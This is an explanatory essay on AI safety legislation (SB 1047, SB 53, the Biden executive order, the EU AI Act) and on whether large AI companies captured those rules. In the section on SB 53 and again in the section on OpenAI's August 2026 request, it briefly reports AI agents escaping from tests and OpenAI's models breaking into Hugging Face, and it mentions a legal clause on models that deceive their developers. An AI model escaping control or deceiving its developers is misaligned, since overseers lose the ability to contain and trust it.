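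The newsletter thezvi described the safeguards as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. The main exception was the rule on release, under which a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, possibly for a kind of harm that had never happened. The attorney general could have sued, and if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

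### Predictions about start-ups and open models

The petition's signatories predicted that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* predicted that companies would leave and California would lose their tax revenue. Part of its case concerned an earlier draft, which required developers to certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury, a crime that carries up to four years in prison in California. Wiener removed the perjury clause and a proposed state agency in August 2024, so warnings about prison don't apply to the bill Newsom vetoed.

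Yoshua Bengio replied to such criticism in an article that month, calling the bill a light-touch first step that left companies to assess their own risks. He pointed out that the $100 million threshold spared start-ups. He also wrote that many of the largest developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required, and that nobody lets drug companies or aircraft makers be the only judges of their own products' safety. An analysis by the California State Assembly, written before the last amendments, also called the requirements "not onerous", partly because of the threshold.

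This answers the concern about direct costs to start-ups well, but it is weaker on the indirect effects. Many small companies build on open models, whose weights a large developer publishes for anyone to download and change. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote under the petition that the bill would make it too risky for large organisations to publish their weights. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it didn't ban open models. But the developer also had to take reasonable care over versions that other people made cheaply, and anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals for far less than $10 million. If an open model became capable enough to help build a biological weapon, its developer might have had no lawful way to publish it. Supporters would say the bill was meant to prevent such releases, but it would still have hindered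 open development. How much would have depended on how soon models became that dangerous and how courts read "reasonable care".

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a subtler prediction under the same petition. He argued that developers who had to guess what a court would call reasonable would copy each other's safety practices, since doing what everyone else does is the best defence in court. New approaches to safety would then carry legal risk. The senior Democrat on the House science committee made a related objection in a letter released by the committee's Democrats. She supported AI regulation in general, but wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Both objections are stronger against the rule on release than against the duty to publish a plan, because a developer can rewrite a plan as the science improves.

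### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or in dangerous settings. He also wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. His message thus criticised the bill both for including too little and for attempting too much. On a Lawfare podcast about the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier found it ironic that critics were split between those two complaints.

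Newsom's first objection resembles Domingos's distinction between AI and its uses. But Newsom also wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month. He wanted a different AI safety law, so his veto gives little support to the view that there should be no such law.

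The veto also means that nobody can know whether the bill would have caused the predicted harms. Suppose an opponent thought California's AI industry had a 90% chance of growing without the bill and a 30% chance with it, while a supporter put both chances at 90%. They disagree only about what would happen with the law. The industry kept growing after the veto, as both expected, so its growth isn't evidence for either view.

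A bill can affect companies before it becomes law, as they prepare for it. Jeffrey Quesnelle, founder of Nous Research, wrote under the petition that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California in response to SB 1047. This is one company's account of its own plans, from someone asking for a veto, but it is the kind of evidence opponents would have needed more of.

### SB 53 as a partial test

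Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its whistleblower protection. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers beyond disclosure.

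| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Illegal | No general ban, but the developer must publish a report on the model |
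| Ability to shut the model down | Compulsory | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No such duty |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 regulates AI itself, so Domingos's objection in principle applies to it. It did no obvious damage in its first year, when the large Californian developers published their plans and kept releasing more capable models. This is evidence against the broadest form of his claim, that any such rule does noticeable harm. It is only weak evidence about what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 leaves out the provisions that opponents of the earlier bill feared most and barely applies to start-ups.

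A subtler problem, for which there is some evidence, is that a law holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI denied it, saying the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

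The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 show what the narrower law, SB 53, left out. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's definition included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A break-in at another company would fit that definition more easily, though lawyers could dispute it. California's emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027, so the public can't yet judge how well the reporting works.

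### The reporting duty in the Biden order

Biden's order of October 2023 was almost 20,000 words long, and most of it assigned tasks to government departments. Northeastern University's *Are we focusing too much on the risks of AI* lists, among these tasks, studies of unemployment and of the use of AI to make weapons. The part that bound companies was short. A developer that was training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, which is enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

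The order didn't require a licence or forbid anyone to release a model. Unlike SB 1047, it had no cost test, so it would gradually have covered smaller companies as computing got cheaper, unless Commerce raised the threshold. That was a fair criticism of its design, but the order hadn't reached smaller companies by the time Trump revoked it. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model of July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than two-fifths of the threshold.

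Many critics worried more about what the order might lead to than about what it required. They argued that once the government has a register of large models, it can easily add tests, licences and bans. This is a reasonable worry about regulation in general, but what agencies did under the order only slightly supports it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making companies report every three months, but it never finished the rule. Another part of the department, which the order had told to study open models, recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor them and advised against restricting them. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Stricter rules might have come in a second term, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

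Some of the agencies' work survived. Trump's officials renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and put less emphasis on safety, but it continued to test models. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers, and government scientists' technical guidance for companies remained available. Companies no longer had a general duty to report. In a statement published by the Center for American Progress, Alondra Nelson condemned the repeal as dangerous.

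AI development did not visibly slow while the order applied. In November 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered about 39% of the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 88% for its new model, o3. Private investment in American AI rose from $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index.

These figures rule out a collapse, but progress might have been faster still without the order. The economists who studied the GDPR could compare European firms with American ones. There was no good comparison group for the Biden order, because it covered every large American developer and the nearest foreign rivals, in China, were struggling with American limits on chip exports.

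Another possible test is whether AI developers stayed below the reporting threshold. French employers often stop hiring at 49 people because many labour rules begin at 50, and developers who found the reporting duty a serious burden might likewise have stopped just short of 10²⁶ operations. But Elon Musk's company xAI apparently did most of the training of Grok 3 while the order was in force, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it used well over 10²⁶. This is only one model, but a few reports to the Commerce Department were probably a trivial cost for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

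### Federal policy under Trump

Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American AI. His allies then tried to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a temporary pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concluded that any future attempt to block state laws would probably have to include substantive federal policy. If so, opponents of state rules may have to accept federal ones.

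In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Because a president can't repeal state laws, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous. California had the most to lose because it had passed 42 AI laws in a decade, according to a Stanford count cited in the California State Senate's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. In February 2026, Wiener suggested that Congress adopt SB 53 as the national standard.

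By autumn the administration had partly returned to safety. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The accord is voluntary, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). SB 1047, by contrast, would have let California's attorney general sue developers that broke its rules.

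## Did large AI companies capture these rules?

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself rather than the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. By that test, a bad law that no company lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is lobbying that fails or improves a law.

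People use "capture" for two nearly opposite outcomes. Most participants in the AI debate mean that established companies successfully lobby for strict rules, such as licensing requirements, that newcomers can't afford to meet. The economist George Stigler described this in 1971. But an industry can also capture regulation by lobbying to weaken or stop rules that would restrict it. Exempting small firms or repealing the rules would remedy the first kind of capture, while the second calls for stricter rules and more independent regulators.

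Lobbying positions alone can't show which of these is happening. Suppose a safety rule would cost every developer $20 million a year and force a small rival to close, which would bring a large company $100 million in extra profit. The large company would gain $80 million from the rule, but it may also sincerely believe that the rule prevents disasters. If the rival would survive, the large company would lose $20 million and have a selfish reason to oppose the rule.

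### What Domingos has said about capture

Domingos has apparently said very little about regulatory capture. In the 2023 debate printed by the Rotman School of Management, he attributed alarm about AI to ignorance, saying that the most "hysterical" people are those furthest from using it in practice. Harris had said earlier in the debate that concern grows as one gets closer to the leading laboratories. Domingos didn't suggest that those laboratories had a commercial motive for raising concerns, and he called what OpenAI was doing "great". He did object to putting AI in the hands of "a committee of regulators or experts", but his reason was that a large public finds more bugs.

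On 5 December 2023, Domingos appeared in *Should AI be regulated?*, an episode of CompCast, the Portuguese competition authority's podcast. The podcast was an obvious place to discuss whether rules protect incumbents, but no remark of his on the subject has surfaced. The capture argument therefore comes from other opponents of regulation.

### Sinofsky's case against the Biden order

Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, made the argument most fully in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, an essay in his newsletter Hardcore Software from the week Biden signed the order. He asked readers to imagine that the government had once feared large databases. In that scenario, IBM could build them, while everyone else had to keep theirs small or follow burdensome rules that IBM had helped write. No small company with a better idea could have raised enough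 money to compete.

Sinofsky thought the order would do this to AI. He counted 29 senior officials with a role in it and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments. He admitted that he didn't know where the compute threshold came from, but guessed that people who had testified before Congress chose a number that wouldn't disturb their own plans.

Some large companies had asked for strict rules. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Microsoft also supported licensing. But Google preferred to rely on existing agencies, and IBM said at the same hearing that the government should regulate how AI is used. Altman also wrote that month that regulatory capture is bad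 and that rules should spare small start-ups and open-source models.

The executive order did not require AI developers to get a licence, so if Altman wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors, he didn't get it. The companies had more visible influence on the order's milder provisions. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers and protect the model weights. Three months later the order made developers of the largest models report on their tests and on how they protected the weights. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that such promises set the agenda for regulation, because officials start from what companies already do. This is influence, but to call it capture one would have to show that it kept out a better rule.

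Sinofsky's details don't match the order well. The order's main threshold was about five times the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so it applied first to the richest companies and did not cover start-ups with smaller general models. Developers reported to the Commerce Department, not to 29 offices. xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023, was one of the first companies to pass the threshold.

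The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a more serious accusation, replayed in the Capitalisn't episode *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* He said Biden officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government would allow only two or three big companies. If officials did say that, it would be strong evidence that they intended to protect incumbents. But Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and lobbied against AI rules, and Biden's executive order did not limit the number of companies.

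Sinofsky's general objection to fixed numbers is better. At the prices used earlier for SB 1047, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $139 million. If that cost halves every two years, it will fall to $10 million in seven to eight years, and a rule meant for large companies will then cover modest start-ups. SB 1047's cost test would have prevented this, and SB 53's revenue test does. The revenue test also exempts a newcomer with billions from investors but few sales from SB 53's main duties. This helps newcomers compete with established companies, but it could leave a dangerous model outside those duties.

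### Capture as a reason for stronger rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, also feared capture but drew the opposite conclusion from Sinofsky. In *Two models of AI oversight* (June 2023), he warned of rules that entrench incumbents "whilst doing too little for humanity". He thought Altman was at least partly sincere but that this didn't matter, because governments shouldn't let any company write its own rules. He wanted independent scientists and civil society involved, government approval before large-scale deployment, outside audits and strong liability laws.

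Independent voices would help prevent weak rules, but they don't by themselves solve Sinofsky's problem, because an approval process costs a small company just as much when a disinterested professor designs it. Marcus partly avoids this by limiting approval to AI deployed at large scale. The argument against regulation also has a gap, because if companies mainly want to avoid rules, having no rules gives them everything they want. The danger of capture is a reason to oppose a particular law only when someone can show how that law favours incumbents.

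### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by stressing a race with China |
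| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or sharing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Winning deference through technical or social prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through news coverage |

Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, and most thought that American policy was not yet captured. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation against competitors, and one of those experts thought that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The sample was small, and the numbers reflect what experts considered important, not how often anything happened. The interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53.

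*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Domingos makes this argument too. It may be convenient for companies, but the studies of the GDPR suggest it is partly true.

The count of 249 is a poor measure of how far companies have captured AI policy, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure that. Their mechanisms include breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, neither of which necessarily changes a rule. They picked 25 of the 100 articles from a collection about regulation and capture. Two people labelled each article, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences.

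### Lobbying over the AI Act

The AI Act provides the best evidence that companies weakened a rule. In 2022 Google told European officials that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves, according to a document that TIME quoted. An industry group that included Microsoft saw no need for a section on such systems. OpenAI also lobbied to soften the draft. Perrigo revealed this a month after Altman asked Congress to require licences.

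In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. The Parliament instead gave developers of these models a separate, shorter list of duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concluded that OpenAI had succeeded. OpenAI did succeed on that point, but the industry group failed to keep a section on these models out of the Act.

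Technology companies lobbied heavily. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, put the sector's annual lobbying budget at €113 million in *Byte by byte* (2023), up from €97 million in 2021. That budget covered every European technology law, and the share spent on the AI Act is unknown. Large companies were not the only ones lobbying. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the start-up Mistral, pressed for an exemption that would have helped the company. Because both a newcomer and the incumbents wanted lighter duties, it is hard to argue that the duties were the incumbents' plan to keep newcomers out.

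Google also argued, much as Domingos does, that governments should regulate applications of AI and not the technology. This doesn't mean he speaks for Google, and the argument has merit, since the same model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants. But the overlap makes it awkward for anyone who shares his view of the AI Act to claim that large companies captured it, because on general-purpose models the largest companies were lobbying for roughly the law he would have preferred.

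Companies kept pressing for looser rules after the Act passed. Meyer (2025) reported that by March 2025 some of the lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared the Commission would dilute the rules for general-purpose models under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic later signed the voluntary code that explains how to follow those rules, while Meta refused. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon and Apple, welcomed the Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk duties but complained that it didn't raise the compute threshold for the most powerful models, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). A group trying to use the rules to keep out competitors would be unlikely to ask for a higher threshold, because it would free smaller developers as well as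 CCIA's members.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) matched parts of the Digital Omnibus to what companies wanted. These matches suggest corporate influence, but the Commission also had its own reason for the delay, since the technical standards were late.

### Positions on SB 1047

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the most advanced models, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. If the largest companies had wanted the bill as a barrier to competitors, we would expect them to have supported it.

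Anthropic and Musk are the exceptions. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including removing penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted some of its requests, and in August the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Musk called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill, which would have applied to xAI's largest models. Both might have hoped to burden competitors, but both would have paid the costs too, and both had warned about AI's dangers for years.

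Companies that wanted weaker rules clearly had influence in Sacramento, but not enough to stop every law they disliked. Three of the richest had asked for the veto, so it might look like capture. But start-ups, academics and several Democratic members of Congress had asked for it too, and Newsom gave reasons that a person could hold without Google's influence. A year later he signed SB 53 despite OpenAI's lobbying.

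### OpenAI's reversal on SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to avoid state rules. In March it asked the Trump administration for protection from state AI bills, according to Meyer's (2025) *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. In May, Altman told senators that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI urged California to align its rules with federal standards and exempt smaller developers from duplicate rules.

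In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents and have stronger cybersecurity throughout training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such duties could protect large companies from competition if they eventually applied to smaller developers, but might also be necessary.

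Because of SB 53's revenue test, the new duties would at first fall mostly on OpenAI's large rivals. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays", so it would gain if Google and Meta had to pay for similar ones. One of Wei's interviewees had described this motive in 2024, saying that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors must match them. OpenAI's proposal may still benefit the public, whatever the company's motive, because monitoring during tests addresses the kind of failure that had just happened.

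Restrictions on open models are a more plausible way for regulation to protect large AI companies from competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can't withdraw a model or update its safeguards once they have published its weights. That is true, but Anthropic also sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, think safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. A rule that required every publisher of weights to prove that nobody could misuse them would have that effect. The effect would be much smaller if the rule covered only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities, and such a rule would also apply to OpenAI's own open models.

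The companies' signatures on the White House Accord in September 2026 are harder to interpret. A company may sign a voluntary pledge because it agrees with it, or because it hopes Congress will then see no need for a law.
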